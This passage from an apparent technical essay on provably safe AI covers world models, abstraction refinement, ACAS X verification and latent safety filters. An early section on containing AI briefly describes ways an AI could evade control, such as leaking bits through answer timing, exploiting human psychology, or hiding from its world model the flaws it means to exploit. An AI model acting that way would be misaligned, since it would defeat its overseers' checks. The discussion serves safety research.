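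Hatfield-Dodds says that verifying that a DNA synthesis machine's products are safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that the machine would only need to check each sequence against a list of allowed ones, which a biosafety board, for example, could write. Leaving human biology out of the world model in this way makes the proof about the machine feasible, but whoever writes the list then has to vouch that everything on it is safe.

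The two sides disagree less about modeling people. Ammann says the approach suits domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She does not expect it to yield safe chatbots, or to suit problems that depend on what particular individuals do. But some of the AI systems she wants to contain might exploit human psychology, and a commenter asks what a sound over-approximation of human psychology would look like.

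A trivial model of people lets them respond to any message in any way. Under this model, any message could lead its reader to cause harm, so only an AI that sends no messages could be certified. Another commenter, interpreting Ammann's proposal, suggests assuming that messages of fewer than N bits are safe. Ammann would have the AI prove that its solution to a problem is the only correct one. The AI could then convey at most one bit, by giving the solution or withholding it, and people could consult it only a limited number of times.

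Nobody knows a safe value for N, as the second commenter admits. The safe value would also depend on the period over which the bits arrive, and an AI could leak extra bits through the timing of its answers. A hundred words of ordinary English carry several hundred bits by the usual estimates, so even a limit of 1,000 bits would rule out a normal conversation.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds rejects the claim that sound over-approximations can be informative enough to be useful, and adds that monitoring an agent at run time would be pointless if one believed the guarantee. The point about monitoring is weak, because the guarantee depends on the model and a monitor can check whether observations still fit that model. Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates describe closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but say that current or near-future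 AI needs rigorous guarantees when they argue that it is important. This complaint is harder to answer, and Ammann's position on chatbots supports it, since that position excludes some of the most widely used AI systems.

### Whether a capable AI proves that sound models exist

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model even in principle. Many of the scenarios they worry about most involve an AI that makes complicated plans and carries them out reliably. They argue that if AI systems can become that powerful, it must be possible to create sufficiently accurate world models.

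The argument shows that some accurate predictions are possible, but a certificate must cover every route to a flooded tank, while a planner can choose one predictable route and correct its errors on the way. To flood the tank, an AI only has to keep the pump adding water, as the agent with the jammed sensor does by accident. If an unexpected leak slows the rise, the AI can observe this and find more water. Someone certifying that the tank never floods also has to allow for everything else that could ever raise the level.

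Certifying safety also requires more reliability than planning a disaster. A plan to cause a disaster is alarming even if it would succeed only nine times in ten, but a model with that level of accuracy is a poor basis for a safety certificate.

Even if an AI had a model good enough for certification, that model might exist only in the weights of a neural network, which would make it a black-box simulator (Level 1) to everyone else. Tegmark, in *Provably Safe AI*, conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that people can extract grows with the network's intelligence. The results Tegmark reports are for software, where the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in one year. A proof checker can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that a list of a tank's inlets is complete. A dangerous AI would also have a motive to leave out whatever it planned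 to exploit. Partly for this reason, Ammann opposes fully automating world modelling and wants people to be able to audit the models.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to write them down, but it isn't evidence that they are true.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

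The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on such models since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme first directed by Dalrymple. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original aim as a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid. In ARIA's early outline, frontier AI would help experts in each field build the mathematical models.

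In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so many of the necessary capabilities would probably arrive without dedicated funding. The programme had focused on controlling physical systems, but it now set out to build a broader toolkit that would also cover software, hardware and multi-agent systems. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration.

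In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that the £18 million meant for machine learning went to the toolkit. She says the programme also changed direction because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. It now aims to make society more resilient to advanced AI.

The thesis calls for a common mathematical language in which people and AI agents can combine discrete, continuous, probabilistic and nondeterministic models. The language must also handle Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability. An engineer could use the language to put the tank's pump, random rain and unpredictable neighbours into one model, but would still have to know that the second inlet exists.

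Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions as proof search scales up. She wants tools that help people find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, with run-time monitoring as a further defence. She in effect accepts Hatfield-Dodds's point that a proof moves the problem to the model, and she directs human effort there. For scientific models of epidemics, climate or the economy, according to the thesis, verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. Consistency is a much weaker target, since a consistent model of an epidemic can still be inaccurate.

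Cybersecurity comes first in the new plan, partly because AI is making cyberattacks easier. The state mapping is also less of a worry there, because people write the rules by which a program's state changes, unlike the rules governing a tank's neighbours. Ammann cites HACMS, a US defence research programme in which verified components, such as the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a £20 million call for three to six teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Other teams will then try to break the software, which can reveal mismatches between the verified model and the running software that the proofs alone cannot.

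### Abstraction as a maintained contract

An audit before deployment cannot catch later changes. Florent Delgrange's February 2026 research agenda, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, treats abstraction as a contract that the agent must continually maintain between the learned model and the real environment. The foundation world model it proposes would persist across tasks, consist of reusable parts, and attach a measure of reliability to each learned representation.

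Delgrange's example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse and must not collide with workers or other robots. After training in the main corridor, it identifies a rarely visited shortcut as promising. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive through it, and the robot has never encountered them. The verifier should therefore mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has enough data about it.

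This removes from the certified set any place with too little evidence for the step condition. The remaining set must still be invariant, so if a passing trolley can push the robot from the corridor into the shortcut, part of the corridor must be removed too.

The amount of data is also an imperfect guide to reliability. If the warehouse manager moves the forklifts to the main corridor overnight, the robot still has plenty of data about that corridor, but all of it is out of date. Delgrange acknowledges that current methods for estimating abstraction error often assume that the data distribution is fixed or that the agent has explored every state.

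One safeguard in the agenda is to keep a set of plausible world models and accept a new policy only if it is provably an improvement under all of them. Existing methods of this kind need a lot of data and do not scale to general environments. As with Bengio and colleagues' weighted theories, a change that appears in none of the models also cannot affect the decision.

For unfamiliar situations, Delgrange proposes having a language model write a new world model as a program. A verifier checks the program against the specification, the robot tries out the resulting policy, and the language model revises the program. Unless people audit each revision, such a model would be at about Level 2. The verifier can find contradictions in the program, but only the trial runs can show that the program describes the wrong warehouse, and by then the robot is already acting on it. When a corridor is blocked,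 the language model also revises the specification, so a later proof might succeed only because the specification is weaker. Delgrange lists specification drift as an unsolved problem.

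## Deriving and refining abstract states from known dynamics

Once a designer has decided what the world model covers, someone has to turn its equations into abstract states with lists of successors. The tank's equations are simple enough to convert by hand. For cars and aircraft, engineers use programs, many of which come from research on hybrid systems. Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with discrete switches. The tank is one, since water flows continuously while the pump switches direction at a level of 5.

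The equations are the detailed model, and the cells with their successors and labels are the abstract model. If the program derives the abstract model correctly, safety claims about the cells also hold for the equations, though not necessarily for the real tank.

### From equations to cells

The program first divides the range of each variable into intervals. The cells are these intervals if there is one variable, rectangles if there are two, and so on. It helps to put a boundary wherever the system switches behavior, because a cell from 4.5 up to 5.5 would contain both levels at which the pump adds water and levels at which it removes water, and its successor list would have to include the successors of both.

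For each cell, the program then computes a range that contains every state reachable in one step, and lists every cell the range touches. Exact ranges are easy to compute for the tank because its equations only add and subtract. Nonlinear equations need an approximation with a bounded error. Peper and colleagues replace the curve with a straight line that touches it at the centre of the cell, then widen the resulting range by the line's largest possible error.

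Suppose the tank also drains through a hole in its floor and loses 0.2√x per step. For the cell [4,5), the tangent line at 4.5 gives losses from 0.4007 to 0.4478. But a tank at exactly 4 loses 0.4, which is outside this range. The line's error is at most half the largest absolute second derivative in the cell times the squared distance from the centre. At the cell's edges, this is 0.5 × 0.00625 × 0.25, or about 0.0008. Widening the range by this much at both ends covers every loss in the cell.

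Computer arithmetic adds another error because it stores only a limited number of digits. The program therefore has to round outward, moving lower ends down and upper ends up. The upper end of the widened range is about 0.44862, so a program that keeps four decimals has to store 0.4487, because the nearest four-decimal number, 0.4486, would cut off part of the range.

Finally, the program labels a cell unsafe if any point in it is unsafe. This satisfies the label condition for cells of any size, but large cells cause false alarms.

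### A false alarm in the repaired tank

The repaired tank's pump adds 0.5 when the level is below 5 and removes 1.2 otherwise, and the disturbance d lies between −0.3 and +1.0. Its certified set was [3,7). Suppose someone cuts an outlet at 6.6, making levels of 6.6 and above unsafe. The cell [6,7) contains both safe and unsafe levels, so it gets the label "unsafe". A tank in [4,5) can reach [4.2,6.5) in one step, which overlaps [6,7), so the abstract model contains a one-step path to failure.

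We can check whether the alarm is real by replaying the path on the equations. The equations take levels in [4,5) to levels below 6.5, and the unsafe levels start at 6.6, so no tank that obeys the equations can fail in this way. Computer scientists call such a path spurious.

Splitting [6,7) at 6.6 fixes this. The upper part, [6.6,7), stays unsafe. In the lower part, [6,6.6), the pump removes 1.2 and the next level lies in [4.5,6.4). The cells [3,4), [4,5) and [5,6) still lead into [3.2,5.5), [4.2,6.5) and [3.5,5.8), respectively. All four ranges lie inside [3,6.6), so this set is invariant, and it contains only safe levels.

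If the outlet were at 6.4, the alarm would be real, because a tank at 4.95 that gains 0.5 from the pump and 1.0 from the disturbance reaches 6.45. No split can remove this path, because the equations allow it, so the designer would have to change the pump or move the outlet.

### Automating the refinement

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated this procedure in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000). A model checker, a program that exhaustively searches a finite model, looks for a path from a starting state to an unsafe one. If there is none, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the program computes, step by step, which detailed states can follow the path. If any reach the end, the program reports a real failure. If none do, it splits an abstract state and searches again.

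Their main example has twelve detailed states in four groups of three, and the model checker proposes a path that visits the groups in order. The path can reach every state in the first two groups but only state 9 in the third, and state 9 does not lead to the fourth group. The abstract model allows the last step only because state 7, which the path cannot reach, does lead there. The program therefore has to put 7 and 9 into different abstract states. The path cannot reach state 8, and state 8 does not lead to the fourth group, so it can go with either.

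States like 8 make a good split hard to find. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the split with the fewest new abstract states is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Without states like 8, the problem can be solved quickly. Their program always groups states like 8 with states like 7, which removes the false alarm but may create more abstract states than necessary.

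When the detailed model is finite, the procedure must end, because an abstract state that contains only one detailed state cannot be split. Clarke and colleagues tested their program on a Fujitsu multimedia processor, whose description Fujitsu's engineers had already cut by hand from about 61,500 lines to about 10,600. Two leading model checkers failed on this design. Theirs refined its abstract model three times and found a previously unknown bug.

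### Continuous motion

Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues extended counterexample-guided refinement to hybrid systems in *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems* (2003). Unlike a processor, which has finitely many states, a hybrid system can include quantities such as a water level that take any value in a range, and many equations of motion have no exact solution.

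One of their examples is a car that drives at constant speed along a straight road beside a canal. When the car drifts onto the left border, the controller steers right until the car is back on the road, then left until it is driving straight again. The first abstract model has about one abstract state for each driving mode and ignores the equations of motion, so in this model the car can go from the road to the border and then into the canal.

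This path is spurious. The edge of the road is 1 unit from the middle, and the canal is 2 units from it. The car leaves the road at an angle of at most 45 degrees, and the controller then turns it along a circle with a radius of about 2.55 units. The car moves at most about 0.75 units further sideways before it points straight ahead, so it stays at least about 0.25 units from the canal.

The program splits the border into states the car can reach from the road and states it cannot, and deletes the step from the reachable states to the canal. Two more paths remain, in which the car visits the right border before it returns to the left one, and the program refutes them in the same way. On the repaired tank, this rule would split [6,7) at 6.5, the edge of the reachable levels, instead of at 6.6. That would also give a proof, because [3,6.5) is invariant.

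Following a whole set of trajectories is the slowest part of the replay. Clarke and colleagues therefore begin with a faster test, which computes how close any trajectory comes to the next set on the path. If this test is inconclusive, they enclose all the trajectories in polyhedra. They also test short pieces of a path, because refuting one piece refutes every path that contains it. For the car, these measures cut the running time from 185 seconds to 20. For a cruise control system with four gears, the existing tool CheckMate took 728 seconds, while the new program took 43 and produced a final abstract model with only 15 states.

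### Refinement that never ends

Refinement may go on forever when there are infinitely many detailed states. Whether a hybrid system can reach an unsafe state is undecidable in general, so no program can answer the question correctly for every such system, although some restricted classes are decidable. For some systems, no finite abstract model is enough to answer the question.

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter. The goal is to determine whether the string MI can be turned into MU using four moves: add a U after a final I, double everything after the M, replace III with U, or delete UU. A program that refines with exact successors never finishes on this puzzle.

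A cruder calculation, refined once, shows that the MU puzzle has no solution. It tracks only the remainder when the number of I's is divided by 3. This remainder starts at 1, and every move either leaves it unchanged or doubles it modulo 3, so it is always 1 or 2. MU has no I's, so its remainder is 0 and it cannot be reached. The over-approximation works because it ignores irrelevant detail, but someone had to think of counting I's.

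Over-approximation during replay can also produce ranges wide enough for a spurious path to appear to survive to the end. A surviving path therefore does not prove that the system can fail. To confirm a failure, the program needs an under-approximation, which contains only states that the system can certainly reach under the equations. Clarke and colleagues argue that when even tight ranges cannot refute a spurious path, the reachable states must lie very close to the unsafe ones. They suggest that engineers may then do better to redesign the system with a larger margin.

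### The cost of more variables

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 intervals per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells, and the race car model, with five variables, would need ten billion. According to Abate, current algorithms build either small abstract models slowly or large ones quickly.

Peper and colleagues' program keeps the number of intervals per variable fixed and moves the boundaries between them to reduce behaviour in the abstract model that the equations do not allow. For each placement of the boundaries, it can recompute the cells' successors with bounded errors, so every placement gives a sound abstract model. The method needs equations that are known, deterministic and smooth.

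They compared it with counterexample-guided refinement and with a method by Weber, Rungger and Reissig (2017), which chooses one shape for all cells. Refinement started from a slightly coarser grid and had a limited number of splits, so that the final models were of similar size. The test systems included a vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle ("unicycle") and a car that a neural network drives up a hill ("mountain car"). The table gives the share of successful starting states for which each method proved success, and its total running time.

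| System and approximate number of cells | Refinement | One shape for all cells | Moved boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, 125,000 | 23%, 1,924 s | 22%, 143 s | 25%, 140 s |
| Unicycle, 1,000,000 | 45%, 4,262 s | 81%, 1,128 s | 79%, 1,098 s |
| Mountain car, 10,000 | 44%, 124 s | 28%, 21 s | 30%, 23 s |

Refinement was the slowest method in all three cases, but it proved more of the mountain car's successful starting states than any other method. Even with a million cells, every method left at least 19% of the unicycle's successful starting states unproved. Peper and colleagues suggest combining the methods, with refinement as the last step.

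### When finer cells help

For a random system, the abstract model gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the system meets its specification. Gracia and Lahijanian point out that smaller cells can make these bounds worse.

Refinement provably works under a condition called vanishing ambiguity. The abstract model assigns a set of distributions to each cell and action, and the distance between any two distributions in the same set must shrink to zero as the cells shrink. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Under this condition, both bounds converge to the best probability that any controller can achieve over a fixed number of steps, and the algorithm reaches any desired accuracy in finite time.

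The interval model, a popular type of abstract model, has no such guarantee when a program builds it from reachable ranges. It gives each next cell its own lower and upper probability. Suppose the original tank's disturbance is equally likely to take any value from −0.3 to +0.3, and the program divides both the levels and the disturbances into intervals of width 0.01. Each disturbance interval can carry a tank from its present cell into either of two adjacent cells. Most reachable cells therefore have a lower probability of zero and an upper probability equal to that of two disturbance intervals.

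The interval model thus allows nearly all the probability to fall in the upper half of the range. The disturbance could then average about +0.15 per step, although its true average is zero. Intervals of width 0.001 would also allow this.

A set-valued model avoids this by recording which group of cells each disturbance interval leads to. Each interval's probability can move only within its group, which is two cells wide, so the ambiguity vanishes as the cells shrink. Gracia and Lahijanian prove this for a broad class of nonlinear systems. They add that their negative result concerns one way of building interval models, and that other ways may do better.

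These results assume that the model is fully known, so the bounds converge to the probability under the equations.

### How refinement can remove a true warning

Refinement removes false alarms, but it cannot find a cause that the equations leave out, and it can even remove a true warning, because the program replays every alarm on those same equations.

For the original tank with the weaker pump, we can start as in the canal example, with an abstract model that ignores the equations and lets the level move from any cell to its neighbours. The model checker finds a path from [5,6) through [6,7), [7,8), [8,9) and [9,10) to an overflow. Under the equations, a level in [5,6) leads into [4.2,5.8), so the program deletes the step from [5,6) to [6,7), and the model checker no longer reports an overflow. But when the unmodelled second inlet is open, the real tank rises through these same cells and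 overflows. The first model included this path only because it ignored the equations, and refinement removed it.

The same would happen with any cause missing from the equations that puts the system on a path they rule out. More computing power would not help, because it would only make the abstract model match the equations more closely.

The deleted steps could still be useful to an auditor. Each deletion depends on a claim about the world, such as "nothing besides the pump raises the level by more than 0.3 per step". A hydraulic engineer who reads this claim next to the overflow path it rules out may be more likely to ask about other inlets than one who reads only the equations.

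### A proof compared with an aircraft system

Work on ACAS X shows what engineers can learn by comparing a verified model with something outside it. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to prevent collisions between aircraft. The version for airliners gives pilots only vertical advice, such as to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or not to descend. The advice comes from a large table that the designers computed by optimising over a probabilistic model of aircraft motion. In flight, the system interpolates between the table's entries.

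In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues report that the table defined 29,212,664 regions over five variables, too many to verify directly with hybrid-systems methods, so they wrote their own model of an encounter between two aircraft. For each piece of advice, they worked out a safe region, which is the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice never comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other aircraft. Using the theorem prover KeYmaera, they proved that no such near-collision occurs in the model if the system only gives advice whose safe region contains the current positions and speeds.

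For example, suppose two aircraft approach head-on at the same altitude with a closing speed of 1,000 knots, and one pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot reacts at once and accelerates upward at a quarter of g, the aircraft needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, and the other aircraft must be at least 9,900 feet (about 1.6 nautical miles) away. If the pilot flies level for 5 seconds before reacting, the required distance grows to about 3 nautical miles. The full model is stricter because it also allows for the pilot moving the wrong way during the delay.

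In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) then compared these regions with run 13, a later version of the table. They checked whether the table's advice at its grid points was among the advice proved safe in the model. Some parts of the table passed, but in others they found situations where following the advice could lead to a near-collision, and they reported these to the ACAS X developers.

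The proof in KeYmaera was correct, but it assumed that the system gives only safe advice. The comparison tested this assumption, which the real table did not always satisfy. Refining the hybrid model would not have revealed this, because the table was not part of that model.

Some of the reported conflicts may be false alarms, because the model rejects advice unless it stays safe for the whole future, even where ACAS X would strengthen or reverse it in time. The comparison can also miss dangers, because it checks grid points. An aircraft is usually between those points, and a cell can be unsafe inside even if all its corners are safe. The comparison also leaves out the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground.

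The model omits some causes of collisions. It assumes perfect sensors, a pilot who follows the advice, and another aircraft that never turns or changes its vertical speed. Jeannin and colleagues defend these assumptions on the grounds that most planes fly in straight lines most of the time. But if the other aircraft also starts to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the first aircraft's climb no longer increases the distance between them. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, say that severe restrictions on the other aircraft's manoeuvres limited what earlier analyses could guarantee in real-world scenarios. An onboard monitor could at least detect when an encounter breaks these assumptions.

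Real accidents can have causes of this type. Jeannin and colleagues mention the 2002 Überlingen collision, which happened after air traffic control and TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, gave conflicting orders. A model in which pilots always follow the system's advice leaves out this conflict, so replaying alarms on that model could never produce the accident.

### Rounding in the verified program

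A program can also differ from its model in its arithmetic. In exact arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 1. A computer that uses standard double-precision numbers gets 0, because it cannot store 10¹⁶ + 1 and rounds it to 10¹⁶. If it subtracts first, it gets 1, so two programs that implement the same formula can disagree.

Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that rounding error can invalidate proofs that no small change to an input, such as an image, alters a neural network's answer. They developed a method that searches for inputs on which such a claim is false for the network as it actually runs. The verifier had not accounted correctly for rounding, so its detailed model differed slightly from the program people would use. They concluded that a verifier must model rounding either accurately or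 conservatively.

Suppose rounding can shift the switching point of the repaired tank's pump by up to 0.1 in either direction. A conservative check then assumes that the pump may add water at any level below 5.1, so the next level can be anything below 6.6. The pump may also remove water at 4.9, which can bring the level down to 3.4. Both results stay within [3,6.6), so the certificate still holds. It would not hold for the smaller set [3,6.5), which the rule from the canal example would have produced, because a tank at 5.05 that gains 1.5 reaches 6.55.

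## What a learned encoder may discard

Refinement needs equations, and for many tasks nobody can write them down. A robot that lifts an open bag of sweets, for example, would need a model of how the bag folds and the sweets slide. Roboticists instead train neural networks on recorded images and actions to produce the abstract states and predict how they change. An encoder turns each observation into a latent state, a vector of numbers that serves as the abstract state. No designer chooses what the numbers stand for, so they may omit facts that matter for safety.

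### From camera images to a latent safety filter

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, build a safety filter from three learned parts:

- The encoder turns camera images into a latent state z.
- A transition model predicts the next latent state from z and the robot's action.
- A failure classifier ℓ scores each latent state. The score is negative when the state looks like a failure, such as sweets on the table.

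People label the training images as safe or failed, which is much easier than writing an equation for a spill. But the classifier recognises a spill only after it has happened. If the robot has already yanked the bag up by its closed end, the sweets will fall whatever it does next, just as the fast car pointed at the edge of the race track will leave it. Nakamura and colleagues therefore look for a value function V that satisfies

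V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted next latent state and the maximum is over the robot's actions. V(z) is then the lowest score the robot will meet from z onward if it always takes the safest action. If V were exact and the transition model had no randomness, the latent states with V(z) ≥ 0 would form a control invariant set of the latent model.

V cannot be computed exactly because a latent state can have hundreds of entries or more (544 in one simulation). A reinforcement-learning program approximates V by practising on predicted latent states, so no real sweets are spilled during training. At run time, the latent safety filter predicts the latent state that each proposed action leads to. If V at that state is above a threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the action it rates safest.

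In a simulated driving task, Nakamura and colleagues chose 250 starting states from which a perfect controller could avoid an obstacle. The backup policy that worked from images avoided it from 240 of them, and one that knew the car's true state avoided it from 246. On a real robot arm, a policy trained on bad examples spilled Skittles in 73.4% of 15 runs without the filter and in 26.4% with it. In three of the four failures with the filter, the policy spilled only one Skittle.

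The training data contained only red Skittles bags. The filter still worked with green and purple ones, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder handled the new bags well enough but that the transition model could not predict how they move. They acknowledge that their implementation offers no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

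A proof about latent states can fail because the latent model mispredicts the next latent state, as seems to have happened with the M&M's. It can also fail when the model predicts every latent state correctly, if one latent state represents both safe and unsafe real states.

### What a prediction error costs

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, measure misprediction by comparing two routes from a real state x to a latent state one step later. Along one route, the real system takes its step f and the encoder E then encodes the result. Along the other, E encodes x and the latent model then takes its own step f_z. The latent model is γ-forward-conjugate if the two results never differ by more than γ:

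‖E(f(x)) − f_z(E(x))‖ ≤ γ, for every real state x in the region of interest.

Both steps use the agent's policy. The formula f∘a ⪯ a∘g from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* compares the same two routes, but forward conjugacy allows a bounded distance between them.

Let φ be a barrier function on latent states that satisfies φ(f_z(z)) ≥ (1 − α)φ(z), where α is a constant above 0 and at most 1, and suppose that φ changes by at most L per unit of distance. The real next latent state lies within γ of the predicted one, so φ is at least (1 − α)φ(z) − Lγ there. If φ(z) is at least −Lγ/α, this lower bound is at least

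(1 − α)(−Lγ/α) − Lγ = −Lγ/α.

By induction, φ never drops below −Lγ/α if it starts at or above that value. The margin Lγ/α does not grow with the number of steps, because the barrier condition pushes φ back toward zero whenever it is negative. Lutkus and colleagues obtain the same margin in continuous time, where γ bounds the error in the latent state's rate of change.

The tank's barrier function, 1 − |x − 5|, satisfies the condition with α = 0.8 and L = 1. Suppose a network predicts the next level with an error of up to 0.2, on top of the disturbance the model already allows. The margin is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the level stays between 3.75 and 6.25. This bound is conservative because [4,6) is still invariant when the disturbance and the error together reach 0.5.

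Two premises are hard to meet in practice. First, γ must bound the error at every real state in the region, whereas training reduces the average error over recorded data. Second, the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues requires that no unsafe real state match a latent state with φ ≥ −Lγ/α. This is the label condition again, and an accurate latent model does not help satisfy it.

### When safe and unsafe states share a latent state

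How much does it cost if the label condition fails? Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, answer with a quantity they call the fiber defect. Let h(x) be a safety function on real states, which is negative exactly when x is unsafe. Unlike a barrier function, h only measures safety and need not satisfy any condition on how it changes. For each latent state z, pick one reference state x_z from its fiber. The fiber defect is

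D(z) = sup [h(x_z) − h(x)],

where the supremum is over all real states x in the fiber that the system can reach. It is the furthest that true safety can fall below its value at the reference while the latent state stays the same.

The tank with an outlet at 5.6 is a simple example, with cells in place of latent states. Let h(x) = 5.6 − x, and take the midpoint 5.5 as the reference for the cell [5,6). Then h is 0.1 at the reference but falls toward −0.4 as the level approaches 6, so the defect is 0.5. Labelling the cell by its midpoint does not account for this defect.

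The transfer bound of Mootz and colleagues combines the two kinds of error. It has three premises:

- φ satisfies the barrier condition in the latent model, and the prediction error is at most γ, so that φ stays at or above −Lγ/α.
- The defects have a finite upper bound D̄.
- φ does not overstate safety at the reference states, so φ(z) ≤ h(x_z).

Every real state x that the system reaches, with latent state z, then satisfies

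h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D̄).

Since x lies in the fiber of z, the definition of the defect gives h(x) ≥ h(x_z) − D(z). By the third premise, h(x_z) is at least φ(z), which proves the first inequality. The second holds because φ(z) ≥ −Lγ/α and D(z) ≤ D̄.

The number on the right is negative unless both errors are zero. The bound therefore limits how unsafe the system can become but does not guarantee safety, because a real state with negative h is already unsafe. To guarantee safety, the designer has to subtract the whole margin from the barrier, so that the filter enforces φ − (Lγ/α + D̄) instead of φ. If this shifted barrier also satisfies the barrier condition, φ stays at or above D̄ and h never becomes negative. The designer has to check the condition again because the original condition allowed φ to fall at the new boundary, which the shifted barrier forbids. If the margin exceeds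 the largest value of φ, no latent state can be certified.

Mootz and colleagues illustrate the bound with two variables. We can think of x₁ as a heater's setting and x₂ as a vessel's temperature relative to its surroundings. The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂, so z = x₁. The agent's action u is the rate at which x₁ changes, and x₂ changes at the rate x₁ − a·x₂, where a determines how fast the vessel loses heat. The safety function is h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂, and the latent barrier is φ(z) = 1 − z.

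Suppose the agent leaves the heater at 0.5, and x₂ starts between −0.5 and 0.8. If a = 0.8, the temperature tends toward 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so it never exceeds 0.8. With x₂ = 0 as the reference, h is 0.5 at the reference and 0.1 at x₂ = 0.8, so the defect is 0.4. The latent barrier is 0.5, and subtracting the defect gives a floor of 0.1. The vessel is therefore safe, and the floor is exact because a vessel that starts at 0.8 has h = 0.1. The weaker bound −(Lγ/α + D̄) is −0.4 here because it uses only φ ≥ 0. Enforcing the shifted barrier would mean keeping the heater at 0.6 or below.

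With slower heat loss, the latent barrier stays the same while true safety declines:

| Heat loss a | Highest x₂ | Lowest true safety h | Latent barrier φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | −0.125 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last three rows, the temperature approaches the value shown without reaching it. The hidden variable is stable in every row, so the defect is finite, but the vessel still becomes unsafe in the last two rows.

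### A failure that leaves no trace in the latent state

If a is negative, the vessel heats itself, as in a runaway chemical reaction. Let a = −1, and let the heater stay at 0. A vessel that starts at x₂ = 0 stays there, so h is always 1. A vessel that starts at x₂ = 0.01 has a temperature of 0.01eᵗ at time t, so h = 1 − 0.005eᵗ, which becomes negative after about 5.3 time units and is about −109 after 10.

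Both vessels have latent state 0 and action 0 throughout, and the latent barrier is 1 for both. The latent model, in which z changes at the rate u, is exact, so γ = 0. A monitor that uses only the latent states and actions, even their whole history, receives the same input from both vessels and must produce the same output. It therefore either misses the failure of one vessel or raises an alarm about the other, which is safe forever.

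The example does not contradict the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues. Every latent state here matches some unsafe real state, so the theorem could not apply to any set of latent states.

Mootz and colleagues prove that no certificate exists for this system, where a certificate is any function of the latent state that never exceeds true safety at a reachable real state. Three properties together rule it out:

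- The latent state never reveals the hidden variable.
- The hidden variable is unstable.
- True safety has no lower bound among the reachable states of a fiber.

A system that does not have all three may still admit a certificate. If the temperature x₂ affected the heater setting with strength c, a monitor could calculate x₂ by subtracting u from the rate of change of z and dividing by c. But with c = 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the measured rate would become an error of 1 in the temperature. If the hidden variable is stable, it stays in a limited range and the defect is finite.

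Bounding the safety function also restores a certificate. Suppose h is instead 1 − x₁ − 0.5·tanh(x₂), where tanh(x₂) levels off at 1 as x₂ grows. The hidden temperature can then lower h by at most 0.5, so φ(z) = 0.5 − z never exceeds h, and any heater setting of 0.5 or below is safe. The vessel still heats itself without limit, but the damage levels off. However, a bounded safety function can give a useless certificate. If the hidden temperature could lower h by up to 2, the best certificate would be −1 − z, which is negative for every heater setting from 0 up. Merely cutting off h at some negative value would also give a certificate that never certifies any setting as safe.

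For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues find that, under some technical conditions, a finite margin exists if h does not depend on any direction that is both unstable and permanently hidden from the latent state. Otherwise, no certificate exists. A designer who knows the system's equations can check this with linear algebra before training a policy.

They also give a more physical example, a cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole by moving along a track. An encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity permits an exact latent model, because without friction the cart's position and speed do not affect the pole. In two simulated runs, the pole starts at the same slight tilt, but one cart starts at rest in the middle of the 4-metre track and the other starts 1.5 metres off-centre and moving. The latent states and actions are identical in both runs, yet the first cart passes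 one end of the track after 9.0 seconds and the second passes the opposite end after 1.8 seconds.

### Why training can drop what matters

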